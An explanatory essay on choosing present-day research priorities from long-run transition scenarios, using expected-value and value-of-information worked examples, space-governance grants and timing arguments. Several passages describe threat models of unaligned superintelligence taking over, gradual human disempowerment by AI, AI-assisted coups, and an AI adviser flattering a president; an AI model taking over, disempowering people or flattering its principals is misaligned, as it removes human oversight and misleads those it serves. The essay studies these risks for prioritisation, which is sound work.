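# How long-run scenarios of civilisational transition can guide which present-day research to prioritise

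## What does it mean to choose research by looking at the far future?

Some funders and researchers choose what to study today by imagining how a civilisational transition might unfold and asking what people would need to know during it. Such a transition would change how humanity lives, produces and governs itself at least as deeply as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Research into which present actions most affect the long-run course of civilisation is often called macrostrategy, although the careers organisation 80,000 Hours says in *Macrostrategy research* that there is no agreed term.

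Suppose the director of a foundation pictures civilisation spreading into space. A legal scholar asks her for three years' salary to work out who may own an asteroid or the best sites on the Moon, although nobody is mining either. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists a legal framework for property claims on offworld resources among the things to start on early. Whether the director should fund the work depends partly on whether she is predicting space settlement, is unable to rule it out, or is hoping for it.

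### Forecasts, scenarios and visions

Börjeson and colleagues (2006), in *Scenario types and techniques*, sort studies of the future by what their user needs to know: what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a target. Teaching material from Aalto University matches these questions to probable, possible and preferable futures. In everyday words they are forecasts, scenarios and visions. (Börjeson and colleagues call all of them scenarios. The narrower sense is more useful here: a scenario is a coherent description of one way the future could go, with or without a probability.)

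If the director is forecasting, she argues that settlement will probably begin within a few decades and that quarrels over ownership will follow, so courts and diplomats will need the law. A critic can dispute the date or the probability.

A scenario need only show that settlement is possible, that arriving without rules would be harmful, and that rules drafted now would help. To decide whether the research is worth doing, people in this field usually use expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In a paper listed on Forethought's *Our research* page, Jordan Stone, Avi Parrack and Moorhouse ask whether the first actor to expand into space could shut everyone else out. They estimate about an 85% chance that growth in space would give that actor a big but recoverable lead, and about a 5% chance that it would give a decisive strategic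 advantage, meaning roughly enough power to dominate all rivals. If the decisive advantage would be more than 17 times as bad as the recoverable lead, the 5% outcome contributes more to the expected harm than the 85% one. An unlikely scenario can therefore justify a research grant, but the reasoning is also easiest to abuse in such cases, since anyone can describe a remote possibility with enormous stakes.

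With a vision, the director starts from a future she wants, say one in which many nations share the resources of the solar system, and works backwards to what would have to happen first. Planners call this backcasting. In this example, governments might have to sign a treaty before any of them had a claim to defend. She has to judge whether people could reach that future, but not how likely they are to do so. A critic can object that the future is unreachable or undesirable.

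Readers often mistake a conditional claim about the future for a prediction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom is an example. His *The Future of Humanity* (2009) names *Limits to Growth*, a Club of Rome report, as one of two works that predicted economic collapse and mass starvation by the 1980s or 1990s. Goeminne and Mutombo, in *The field of scenarios*, hold that the report showed where the world was heading if no profound change occurred. The missing collapse refutes the report if Bostrom's reading is right, but on Goeminne and Mutombo's reading a critic would first have to show that no profound change had occurred.

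Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, writing about nanotechnology, wanted to drop prediction altogether. They argued that preparing for the future takes knowledge, an ability to learn from experience, attention to the present and healthy institutions. Bostrom answers that every item on their list depends on a prediction. People can learn from experience only if the future resembles the past in the relevant way, and they can't pick a resilient institution without some idea of what it will have to withstand. He adds that policy arguments, including those over research funding, often rest on unspoken assumptions about humanity's future, so it is better to state them. This seems right, but the director needs more. Even if some prediction is unavoidable, it doesn't follow that anyone can predict disputes over asteroids. When people cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the list of possible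 outcomes, they face deep uncertainty, and they lack most of the inputs for an expected-value calculation.

### The main families of transition scenario

Bostrom sorts humanity's long-run prospects into extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity.

Extinction is the simplest scenario to describe. The philosopher John Leslie put the chance that humanity fails to survive the next five centuries at 30%. Bostrom argued in 2002 that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster, with no time limit, below 25%. He grants that such figures may partly reflect publication bias, because people who find the threats severe are more likely to write books about them. He defines an existential risk as a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, so a pandemic that killed 95% of people would not qualify if the survivors could recover.

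In recurrent collapse, civilisation falls and recovers in an endless cycle. Bostrom finds this scenario hard to defend, because the cause would have to strike every advanced civilisation and resist every attempt to fix it, yet never kill everyone. The pattern also becomes less likely the longer it has to last. If, for illustration, each cycle had a 5% chance of ending in extinction or in a breakthrough to something new, the chance that the pattern would still be running after 100 cycles would be 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%.

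A plateau means that development stops at or somewhat above today's level. Bostrom considers several explanations, such as technical barriers, and finds each weak. A deliberate halt would have to be worldwide and permanent, with no country or underground movement continuing development. He considers a plateau easier to sustain than endless collapse, because a very stable political system with strong surveillance powers might preserve itself. That would be lock-in, a state in which values, institutions or the distribution of power become very hard to change for a very long time.

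Bostrom uses "posthumanity" to mean any level of technological or economic development that radically changes the human condition, for instance through vast populations or very long lives. It doesn't require altered bodies, and civilisation could reach it gradually or suddenly. He argues that the longer the period, the less likely civilisation is to stay within the human condition throughout. On this argument, plateau and recurrent collapse become unlikely in the very long run, and extinction and posthumanity become the most likely outcomes.

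Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), a group led by Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, use different categories in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*: status quo, catastrophe, technological transformation and astronomical trajectories. Their catastrophe category includes both extinction and collapse. They treat expansion into space separately because a civilisation confined to Earth can last only until the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable, in a few hundred million to a few billion years, whereas stars should go on shining for about 10<sup>14</sup> years.

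They also connect the trajectories to present priorities. As an illustration they take time-neutral total utilitarianism, an ethical view that counts all welfare equally whenever it occurs, and they are careful to add that some of the co-authors reject it. On that view, each of five candidate priorities needs something to be true about the world:

- Reducing the risk of extinction comes first if people can affect that risk and if lesser catastrophes would leave the long-term trajectory unchanged.
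- Reducing the risk of losing advanced civilisation comes first if people can affect that risk and survivors would be unlikely to recover.
- Hastening technological breakthroughs, and making sure they improve welfare, requires that people now can influence them.
- Hastening space colonisation, and making sure it improves welfare, requires the same of colonisation.
- Improving near-term welfare comes first if nothing done today can change major catastrophes, breakthroughs or colonisation.

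The choice between preventing extinction and preventing lesser catastrophes depends largely on whether survivors could rebuild. Bostrom found it hard to think of a plausible collapse that humans survive but can never recover from. Baum and colleagues are less sure, and they worry more about whether industry would return than about farming. Industry arose independently only once, in Britain. China, Greece, India and Rome had advanced agricultural civilisations and large trading networks without ever developing it, and people have since burned the most accessible fossil fuels. But ruined cities would hold plenty of refined metal, and water power is fairly easy to tap. A single historical case can't settle whether industry would return, and even for agriculture, the group drew its probability curve by hand to show how tentative it was. If recovery is doubtful, work on preserving heirloom crops,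 or on producing food when dust blocks the sunlight, becomes more important relative to work on threats that would kill everyone.

Environmental researchers developed another family of scenarios, which span decades. The Global Scenario Group, convened by the Stockholm Environment Institute in 1995, used three classes: Conventional Worlds, Barbarization and Great Transitions. Raskin (2022) describes these as structural continuity, regressive devolution and progressive transformation, respectively. In Barbarization, according to In These Times' *A Great Transition*, instability overwhelms society's capacity to adapt and civilised norms erode. A Great Transition leads to richer lives, solidarity and a healthy planet.

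In *Great Transition*, Raskin, Banuri and colleagues (2002) divide history into the Stone Age, which lasted roughly 100,000 years, Early Civilization, about 10,000, and the Modern Era, some 1,000. They suppose that the passage to a "Planetary Phase" will take about 100. Each period is about a tenth as long as the one before, but they admit that the historical record can be divided in other ways, and the last figure is their own hypothesis. They also say that they aim to advance one of their scenarios, the Great Transition. The work therefore combines scenarios with a vision, and a funder who accepts the group's description of the possibilities may still reject its goal. Twenty years later, in *The Coming Struggle*, Banuri (2022) agreed with colleagues who stressed the persistence of Conventional Worlds and a growing threat of Fortress World and Breakdown, two of the darker variants.

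MacAskill and Moorhouse focus more on how fast civilisation changes than on where it ends up. They expect that once AI can stand in for human researchers, it will drive a century of technological progress in under a decade. Their argument rests mainly on growth rates. Worldwide human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that AI research effort would grow about 25-fold a year, because models would become ten times more efficient to run each year and the computing power available to run them would grow 2.5-fold. Once AI research effort rivals human effort, the total starts to grow at roughly the AI rate.

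To convey what that would feel like, MacAskill and Moorhouse compress the years 1925 to 2025 into a single decade. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Since people would think no faster than before, they also describe an equivalent scenario in which technology keeps its normal pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They argue for preparing early, instead of leaving everything to later AI systems, because decisions that are hard to reverse would arrive faster than institutions can handle them.

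Bostrom sets out a fair objection from sceptics of such accelerations. The easiest improvements come first, so progress accelerates only if research ability grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems, and a feedback loop alone doesn't guarantee that. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly agree, and expect slower gains in fields such as drug development, where experiments take time.

A transition can also happen without any explosion or collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people might gradually lose influence as firms, governments and cultural life come to rely on AI for work and judgement that humans used to supply. Institutions that no longer need people would have less reason to serve them. Each step could look sensible to those who took it, and there would be no identifiable day on which control passed. This scenario calls for research into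 ways to detect slow change, because preparing for a sudden takeover would not provide them. 80,000 Hours reports that some people have begun trying to measure disempowerment by AI within society.

### Who does this work

The distinction between asking what could happen and asking what should happen is about as old as scenario planning. At RAND, a research institute, the American strategist Herman Kahn wrote about the future in stories told as if by people living in it, and he gave the method its vocabulary by calling them "scenarios". According to Wikipedia's article *Scenario planning*, one of his most controversial uses of the method was to suggest that a nuclear war could be won. He founded the Hudson Institute in 1961 and turned to social forecasting and public policy. Over the same period in France, Gaston Berger was developing *La Prospective*, which guided policy with normative scenarios,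 or visions of what should happen.

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, as Aeon recounts, and made distant futures and human extinction subjects of full-time academic research. The Global Priorities Institute, also at Oxford, studied how to compare the world's problems and published a research agenda in 2024. Both institutes have since closed.

80,000 Hours considers Forethought, which started in mid-2024, the clearest current example of an organisation devoted to AI macrostrategy. Forethought lists 82 pieces of research, on subjects from AI-enabled coups to data centres in orbit. In one, Oscar Delaney and Mia Taylor propose that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" to enforce a narrow universal code, and they count lock-in among the drawbacks. The AI Futures Project writes detailed scenarios of AI development, and the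 Center on Long-Term Risk and Rethink Priorities both have people working on related questions.

Very few people work in this field. In a guide from December 2025 or later, 80,000 Hours estimates that "probably only dozens" of people do dedicated, AI-relevant macrostrategy research. This is a guess from an organisation that wants more people to do such research, and it leaves out those who build scenarios for climate or sustainability research.

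## How does a scenario become a ranking of research projects?

With perhaps only dozens of people doing this research, a funder has to decide which question to pay for first. A scenario doesn't settle that by itself. To get from a scenario to a project, she has to go through five steps:

1. Describe the scenario, for instance that mining companies reach the asteroids before any clear law covers them.
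2. Identify a decision that people would face in it, such as whether governments should recognise the first company's claim.
3. Find a question whose answer would change that decision.
4. Name the people who would use the answer, perhaps the diplomats negotiating a treaty.
5. Check that the answer would reach them before they had to decide.

Many important-sounding questions have answers that would not change anyone's plans, so finding one that would affect a decision is harder than it looks. One such question comes from work on *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The day after releasing it, the group published *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, a list of research it wanted to see. One suggestion is to study how much AI software progress would slow down if governments restricted only the experiments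 that need huge amounts of computing power. If it would not slow down much, governments would need another method, such as limiting the total supply of computing power.

Many scenario exercises do not produce a ranking. AI Impacts, a research group, collected topics at a workshop on multipolar scenarios, in which no single AI or group dominates. It describes its *List of multipolar research projects* as inclusive, not prioritised. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 59 computing papers that used scenarios and found five main purposes, none of which was deciding which research to fund: learning what stakeholders need, helping marginalised groups imagine new technology, provoking ethical reflection, anticipating risks, and exploring how people might react to a technology before its launch.

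### Working forwards and backwards

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill described two ways to find the questions. One is to start from a new capability, in his case AI that matches a human at some crucial tasks, work out what changes to expect over the following decade, and see what problems arise. The other is to start from a future that people would feel really good about and reason backwards to how they could fail to reach it.

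The two directions can lead to different research even when the subject is the same. Suppose the foundation director works forwards from robots that can build more robots out of asteroid metal. A firm that landed a year before its rivals might have far more robots than them by the time they arrived. Governments would have to decide early whether to limit that growth. They would also need to know whether anyone on Earth could measure how fast an asteroid factory was expanding, which is a question for engineers more than for a legal scholar.

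Planners have a standard procedure for working backwards from a scenario, called backcasting. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a handbook from the British government's science office (GO-Science), divides it into seven steps. A group of 8 to 16 people starts from a preferred future, lists how it differs from the present, and builds a timeline by asking at each point what had to happen before that. The group then scores each critical event as wholly, partly or not at all within its control. It plans how to bring about the events it can control and how to influence the rest, then draws up an action plan. The process takes four to five hours over two workshops, plus preparation.

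If the director wants many nations to share the resources of the solar system, her timeline might run back from a working tribunal to a treaty, then to an agreed definition of "taking" a resource, and then to someone who drafts that definition. She can fund the drafting, but only governments can sign the treaty. By scoring the events, she learns at the start that the research could go perfectly and still have no effect if governments don't sign.

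(The same toolkit also has a procedure for shaping a research agenda, and it uses neither scenarios nor backcasting. The group surveys experts, interviews decision-makers, looks for early signs of change, and then writes down what it doesn't know.)

*AI 2040* is a preferred future worked out at much greater length. The AI Futures Project calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, it comes with over a dozen supplements on implementation, and in the story America "makes only good choices" while everyone else behaves naturally. This detail exposed problems that a vaguer plan would have hidden. For example, the scenario caps the build-up of computing power and lets companies trade permits under the cap. Regulators could compare chips by calculations per second, but robots have no equally natural measure, so someone needs to find one or design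 a different policy.

The disadvantage is that such questions depend on the plan. The group acknowledges that many of its suggestions are relevant only if governments have greatly slowed the intelligence explosion. Working backwards also requires a goal, and MacAskill admitted in the same interview that he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like.

### From asteroids to a legal research grant

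The case for paying the legal scholar begins with a claim in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that whoever first reaches the rest of the solar system, or other stars, could keep what they take. Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so industry could grow far larger in space than on Earth. A country or company that got there first could turn a temporary technological lead into lasting dominance without attacking anyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with Russia, which expanded its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because of better military technology. Russia still owes much of its power to that land.

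The comparison is selective. Spain and Britain also seized vast territories while they were ahead, but later lost nearly all of them. Those territories were overseas, so they may resemble asteroids more than Siberia does.

MacAskill and Moorhouse make a different argument about other stars. The first missions wouldn't need to carry people, only enough information and machinery to start a new civilisation. Star systems also appear to be easier to defend than to attack. If so, the first arrivals could hold them indefinitely, and the initial division of the stars would become permanent. Nobody can yet test whether defence would be easier, because that depends on weapons that haven't been built.

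If early arrivals can keep what they take, the rules have to exist before they leave. Some writers reach a similar conclusion about government inside a Mars settlement. *Cooperative Sovereignty on Mars* (2026) reports Waller's view that the first permanent settlements will almost inevitably be authoritarian in practice, because small, isolated groups struggling to survive need unity of command. Wylie argues that settlers must plan their rules and norms before departure. Wójtowicz and Szocik are more hopeful and think democratic or technocratic systems are most likely.

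A sceptic could reply that rules will develop without any preparation. *Celestial Anarchy* argues that people on Earth have enforced property rights privately where no government did, and that they could do the same in space. This is a good reply to the worry that mining companies couldn't do business there. It is a weaker reply to the fear that one country or company will dominate, since private enforcement tends to favour whoever is strongest.

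The scholar could also study whether the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which prohibits territorial claims on celestial bodies, lets governments support their citizens' property rights there. *Celestial Anarchy* reads the treaty as preventing this. *Property and sovereignty in space* instead proposes enacting property rights that are consistent with the treaty, and warns that without national laws for settlers, a country might withdraw from it to protect its companies. If the treaty rules such rights out, a government that wants them has to amend it or leave it. If the treaty permits them, a national law is enough, so the scholar's answer would change what the government decides to do.

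The weakest assumption is that someone would use that answer in time. MacAskill and Moorhouse think governments will probably make major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and point out that the last significant one has stayed effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years. The new agreements would be well worth influencing, but a scholar who starts in late 2026 and reports after three years will be too late. Shorter projects have a better chance. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* mentions a six-month fellowship on space governance, with three full-time scholars and some help from experts in space law.

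Even if researchers answer the question in time, a government has to want to act on the answer. The country with the best chance of seizing the asteroids has the least reason to accept a rule against it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that if seizing resources clearly broke international law, other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could. That seems plausible, but it makes the value of the research depend on how willing those countries are to confront a stronger one, which a legal scholar can do little to influence.

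Forethought proposes eight projects, ordered roughly by how excited it is about them, and puts a space governance institute seventh. It is much less confident about this project than about the others, because space might become relevant only late in an intelligence explosion. In that case, later researchers might be able to do the work instead.

Before funding the scholar, the director can check whether anyone would use the research. GO-Science advises involving decision-makers throughout a project instead of presenting them with a final report, and warns that it is hard to prove afterwards that the work had any effect. The director could ask a treaty negotiator what he would do differently depending on what the research found. If he wouldn't do anything differently, she should at least look for another user before funding it.

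A failed check isn't conclusive, though. In 2012 and 2013, MacAskill attended seminars for Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which frustrated him because he thought they were "pie-in-the-sky" and wouldn't have much impact. He now regards the book as enormously influential. His example shows that people can underestimate how much others will use a piece of research, but he chose it because it succeeded, so it is little evidence of how often speculative work gets used.

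### Putting numbers on the projects

The director can turn the five steps into a formula. For each scenario, she multiplies three things: the probability of the scenario, the chance that the result would be ready and that people would use it, and the difference it would then make. The value of the project is the sum over all the scenarios:

V = Σ p(s) × u(s) × d(s)

Here s stands for a scenario, p for its probability, u for the chance that the result is ready and used, and d for the difference it makes. Each scenario needs its own estimate of u, because a fast transition leaves less time to finish the research and persuade anyone to use it.

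The difference, d, is relative to what would have happened without the project, so a project can have little value even when the stakes are enormous. Delaney and Taylor proposed the superintelligent nightwatchmen in Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026). They expect, though not with certainty, that people will realise before the probes leave that colonists shouldn't govern themselves without any outside constraint. If they are right, their paper matters mainly in the cases where people would otherwise have realised this too late.

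Some published lists suggest how a project's value could differ between scenarios. Finnveden's *Non-alignment project ideas for making transformative AI go well* (2024) collects projects that would be especially valuable if AI transforms the world within about ten years. Most would be valuable even if AI were certain to share human intentions, and some would be especially valuable if it were certain not to share them.

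Here is an invented example with three projects and three scenarios. The units are arbitrary, and each entry already combines the chance that a project's results are used with the difference they would make.

| Project | A: fast transition (probability 0.3) | B: slow transition (0.6) | C: collapse (0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rules for a fast transition | 100 | 10 | 0 | 36 |
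| 2. Recovery after collapse | 0 | 5 | 200 | 23 |
| 3. Better collective decision tools | 40 | 40 | 10 | 37 |

The expected value of the rules, for example, is 0.3 × 100 + 0.6 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 36. The decision tools rank first, although they are the best choice only in a slow transition.

The decision tools' lead is tiny. If the probability of collapse stays at 0.1, the rules overtake them once the probability of a fast transition passes about 0.31. Nobody can distinguish 0.30 from 0.31 for an event like this, so the director should treat the two projects as tied.

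The recovery project looks clearly worse, but its position isn't secure either. Suppose the probability of collapse is 17% instead of 10%, and that of a slow transition is 53% instead of 60%. Recovery then comes first with 36.7, the rules score 35.3 and the decision tools 34.9, so the whole ranking has reversed. (There are methods of choosing from such a table without any probabilities.)

Misjudging the chance that a result will be ready and used can matter just as much. Suppose the 100 in the table stands for a result worth 200 that has a 50% chance of being ready and finding a user. If the real chance is 25%, the entry falls to 50 and the expected value of the rules falls from 36 to 21, which puts them last. The director knows less about this chance than about any other number for the asteroid project.

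### What it is worth to know the scenario in advance

The director could also pay for research into which scenario is coming. The value of information is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if one learns something before making it. If she knew the scenario in advance, she would fund the rules before a fast transition, the decision tools before a slow one, and recovery before a collapse, for an expected value of 0.3 × 100 + 0.6 × 40 + 0.1 × 200 = 74. Without that knowledge she can expect 37 at best, so perfect information is worth 74 − 37 = 37.

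Real research provides only a fraction of this value, partly because a study usually answers only part of the question. If a study established for certain whether the transition would be fast, but couldn't distinguish a slow transition from a collapse, the director would fund the rules if the transition was going to be fast and the decision tools otherwise. Her expected value would rise to 55, so the study would be worth 18.

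A study can also give the wrong answer. If this one were right only 80% of the time, whichever answer was true, it would be worth 10.6. At 60% it would be worth 3.2. If the 80% study had an even chance of arriving after she had committed the money, its value would halve to 5.3, about a seventh of the value of perfect information. She would still have to subtract the study's cost. If no possible finding could change her choice of project, the study would be worth nothing for this decision.

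A realistic example is the AI Futures Project's best guess that a tenfold cut in the computing power available for AI research would make an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% confidence interval from 3.5 to 8. Most of this uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast AI software is improving now. A good study of software progress could narrow the range and help governments choose a policy. It couldn't establish whether governments would make the cut, so the director would still be unsure whether to prepare for a fast transition or a slow one.

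### When others fund the same work

The entries in the table should describe what the director's next grant would add, not how important the subject is. If other funders already support decision tools, another grant might achieve only half as much in every scenario. Its expected value would then fall from 37 to 18.5, and decision tools would drop from first place to last.

Each grant she makes also reduces how much the next grant to the same project would achieve. If a second grant to any project achieved half as much as the first, she should fund the decision tools first (37), then the rules (36), then recovery (23), and then the decision tools again (18.5). With enough money for three grants, she would fund all three projects, and the exact order would matter much less. This assumes the projects don't affect one another. But better decision tools might help governments write better rules,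 which would be a reason to fund the tools early.

How neglected a project looks depends on how broadly one defines the field. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* counts roughly 400 to 500 people working directly on the governance of space. When 80,000 Hours wrote the profile, it thought fewer than five of them were researching it with the long-term future in mind, and together they might amount to no more than one full-time person. The legal scholar would be joining a fairly established profession by the broader count, but she could double the research effort by the narrower one. If the narrower count was still right when Forethought began its fellowship, three full-time scholars would have roughly quadrupled that effort, and the next one would add proportionally less.

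Neglect can also be a sign that researchers can't yet make progress on a topic. Space lawyers may have left asteroid claims alone because nobody had thought of the long-run stakes, or because they had concluded that they couldn't say anything useful until somebody started mining. Only the first explanation makes the grant more attractive, and the director can find out which is true fairly easily by asking some space lawyers.

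## Which research must be done before the transition, and which can wait?

Suppose the space lawyers tell the director that they will have something useful to say about asteroid claims once mining starts. The research may be worth doing then, but not yet. Before postponing it, she needs to know what she would lose by waiting and who would do the work later.

### Why the year matters

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2014) asks when different kinds of work do the most good. His main reason for waiting is that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is, or what would help. He calls this nearsightedness. He imagines someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer. She may then find that AI wasn't the biggest risk, that she chose an unimportant part of it, that mainstream AI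 researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. She couldn't have known any of this at the start, but waiting would have made her less dependent on luck.

Ord thinks it quite plausible that specific research done now has less than a tenth of the expected value it would have later. He doesn't derive the figure, but it isn't outlandish. He gives four reasons: the researcher may pick the wrong risk, choose the wrong way to address it, do something others would have done anyway, or struggle with a task that later tools would make easy. If each of these independently left 56% of the value, about a tenth would remain (0.56<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.1). Someone who thinks each leaves 80% would get about 41%, and would have much less reason to postpone the research.

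Other considerations favour starting early. One is course setting, which means finding out whether people are heading in the wrong direction and redirecting them if they are. For example, a movement might be training specialists in one risk when it needs generalists, and the sooner it finds out, the fewer people it trains for the wrong job. Ord counts his own essay as course setting, and a study of which scenario is coming would also count.

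Self-improvement also brings benefits for longer if it comes first. Ord uses the term only for lasting gains that need little upkeep, such as a degree, political influence, or an organisation that runs better and is less likely to collapse.

Investing early can also increase the labour available later. Money in the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruiting can be much faster, and Ord thinks an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work. This growth slows once the people who are easiest to interest have joined. Ord also warns that a movement that grows too fast may lose its core values or fall apart.

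Some work has to happen in order, which Ord calls serial depth. Builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are, and deep research may also need a long chain of results. Ord is least certain about this reason for starting early. The business examples he knew of had a timescale of a couple of years at most, which doesn't justify starting decades ahead.

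He advised spending the following decade mostly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leaving most research on specific risks for the decades after that. Money, influence and supporters are fairly safe from nearsightedness because people can redirect them later. He guessed that early work on growth or direction could produce ten times as much value as premature research.

Ord allowed some exceptions. Early specialist research might show whether a risk is credible, win academic respect for the subject, or give a movement something to show its donors. He counted these as benefits to course setting and growth. A commenter in 2014 thought the two kinds of work were harder to separate, because a group that only talks about doing research attracts people who like to talk about research, and because people learn things from concrete work that they don't learn by planning. This seems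 right, and it weakens the case for a decade of mostly preparatory work, although funders still have to decide how much research is enough.

In January 2026, Toby Tremlett returned the essay to the front page of the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. He asked whether the community had divided its resources well since 2014, and polled readers on whether it should have invested more in community growth at the expense of research. The commenter Mjreard leaned towards growth, arguing that the community still lacked the talent and power that big problems demand, and that people had several times drawn resources away from projects that were good at recruiting. Ulf Graf suggested learning from the School for Moral Ambition, which had got Harvard students to consider meaningful careers over highly paid ones. Clara Torres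 Latorre said her answer depended largely on her view that people who expect advanced AI soon dominate the discussion too much.

These are a few opinions from people inside the community, none of whom compares what an extra recruiter would have achieved with what an extra researcher would have. Clara Torres Latorre's answer points to the difficulty that Ord's advice depends on the deadline. When he wrote, a survey of experts put the median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI at 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers, so he expected to have 25 to 35 years. If the transition came in 2030, a community that had spent its first ten years on growth would have had six left for specialist research.

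### When later AI systems could do the work

Ord mentioned that people might later build tools that make the research easier. If AI can eventually do the research itself, this becomes the main argument for deferral, or leaving a question to later researchers, human or AI, who should answer it better or with less effort.

A sceptic could argue that the only research worth doing now is on alignment, which means making superintelligence reliably do what the people responsible for it intend. On this view, if superintelligence isn't aligned, it will take over and no other preparation will matter. If it is aligned, people can ask it to solve everything else.

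*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts part of this argument. If AI will soon speed up drug discovery dramatically, paying people to search for drug candidates by hand has limited value, because what they find helps only until AI arrives and discovers far more. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think that nanotechnology and technology for shaping human preferences will probably come late enough that most preparation can wait, though they would still like a few people to develop expertise in both.

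MacAskill and Moorhouse would not defer a problem that arrives before AI can solve it. Their clearest example is a seizure of power. A politician or the head of an AI company might use AI well short of superintelligence to take complete control of a country or company. More capable systems would follow, but the people who had seized power would control those too, so nobody else could ask a superintelligence to undo the coup. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than an AI takeover, because a takeover is surely easier when the AI has human accomplices who already hold some power. Research into safeguards against coups would therefore come too late if it were left until superintelligence arrives.

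Sometimes people can postpone a problem rather than rush research on it. For example, governments might agree not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system for a while, and use the time to get better advice.

Another reason not to wait is that the chance to act on a problem may close before the problem arrives. Governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and those norms could affect how many countries later build drone armies. Politicians and chief executives also usually hold their positions for years, so the people in charge during an intelligence explosion may be those who were in charge just before it. If they haven't learned the background before it starts, they may not have time to learn it afterwards.

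Research can wait only while there is still time to act on its results. Suppose governments must agree a treaty by the start of 2035. Researchers need two years to work out what it should contain, and governments then need four years to negotiate it. Human researchers must therefore start by the beginning of 2029. If AI could do the same research in a month, the work could wait until the end of 2030, but no longer, because faster research wouldn't necessarily speed up the negotiations. AI that arrived in 2032 would be too late for this treaty.

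Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will end up with the power, because a country that has already won no longer has any reason to share. Before then, the United States and China could each promise that, if it builds superintelligence first, it will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that a country would value a guaranteed 20% of power and resources more than a 20% chance of having all of them. If value rises with the square root of resources, for example, the guarantee is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, and the gamble is worth 0.2. A government that valued every additional unit of power equally would be indifferent between the two.

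The agreement is weak because the winner could also break its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that such credible commitments would be very challenging, and hope that AI could help with them. But that AI would come too late if it arrived only once the winner was obvious, so research on enforcement, like the agreement itself, would have to begin early.

They would also start early on anything that makes useful AI help available sooner. Researchers can collect data to train a system for a particular subject, or turn a vague problem into questions that AI could answer. Officials can change the procurement and privacy rules that keep civil servants from using the best models. During an intelligence explosion, getting help even a few months earlier could be very valuable. The kind of help would also matter, since a system that flatters a president is a worse adviser than one that disagrees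 with him. Decisions about how AI advisers should behave, and who may use them, could carry over to much more capable systems.

The same test works for research on transitions unrelated to superintelligence, such as the director's project on recovery after collapse. A collapse could destroy the laboratories, computers and universities needed to do the research later, so the people who need the answers may be unable to produce them. She can defer that project only if she thinks the collapse is a long way off.

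The test excludes very little. MacAskill and Moorhouse find that time to act may be running out on concentration of power, competitive pressures, value lock-in, digital minds and space governance. Almost anyone asking for a grant can argue that some norm in their field is about to become hard to change. The director should ask which decision is about to become irreversible, who will make it, and when. If an applicant can't answer, their research can probably wait.

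### What uncertainty does to the case for waiting

*What would adults in the room know about AI risk?* grew out of a retreat session, credited to Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, on which questions people need to answer soon if the transition to advanced AI is to go well. A strict way to choose them is to assume that any question about the later stages can wait unless somebody gives a good reason to study it now. Under this rule, the director would fund research into what AI will do to governments over the next few years and which early choices will be hard to reverse. She would postpone research into how to divide up galaxies, apart from a cheap first look in case she had misjudged the timing.

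The argument for this rule is that open questions far outnumber the people who can work on them. If AI later multiplied the research effort on a question by a hundred before anyone needed the answer, work on it today would hardly matter.

The argument is strong if the extra effort is certain to arrive, but even moderate doubt weakens it a lot. Suppose one more unit of work is worth one divided by the total amount of work on the question, as happens when every doubling of the total adds the same amount of value. In a field that ends up with 10 units of work, another unit is worth 0.1. If AI brings the total to 1,000 units, another unit is worth 0.001, a hundred times less. But if the two outcomes are equally likely, the expected value is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.001, or about 0.05, so the director should discount the project by a factor of about two rather than a hundred.

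| Chance that AI brings the total to 1,000 units in time | Expected value of one more unit today | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1 | none |
| 50% | 0.0505 | about 2 times |
| 90% | 0.0109 | about 9 times |
| 99% | 0.00199 | about 50 times |
| 100% | 0.001 | 100 times |

Nearly all the expected value of funding a late-stage project now comes from the case where the help doesn't arrive. A late-stage project that was otherwise three times as good as the best early-stage one would still be worth funding over it if the help had a 50% chance of arriving, but not if the chance were 90%.

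The same assumption about returns also implies how to divide a team. A director might have 16 researchers and three equally important questions that nobody else is working on. If the chances that AI will make today's work on them redundant are 0%, 50% and 90%, she should assign 10, 5 and 1 researchers respectively. The second and third questions get less attention than the first, but still much more than a quick look.

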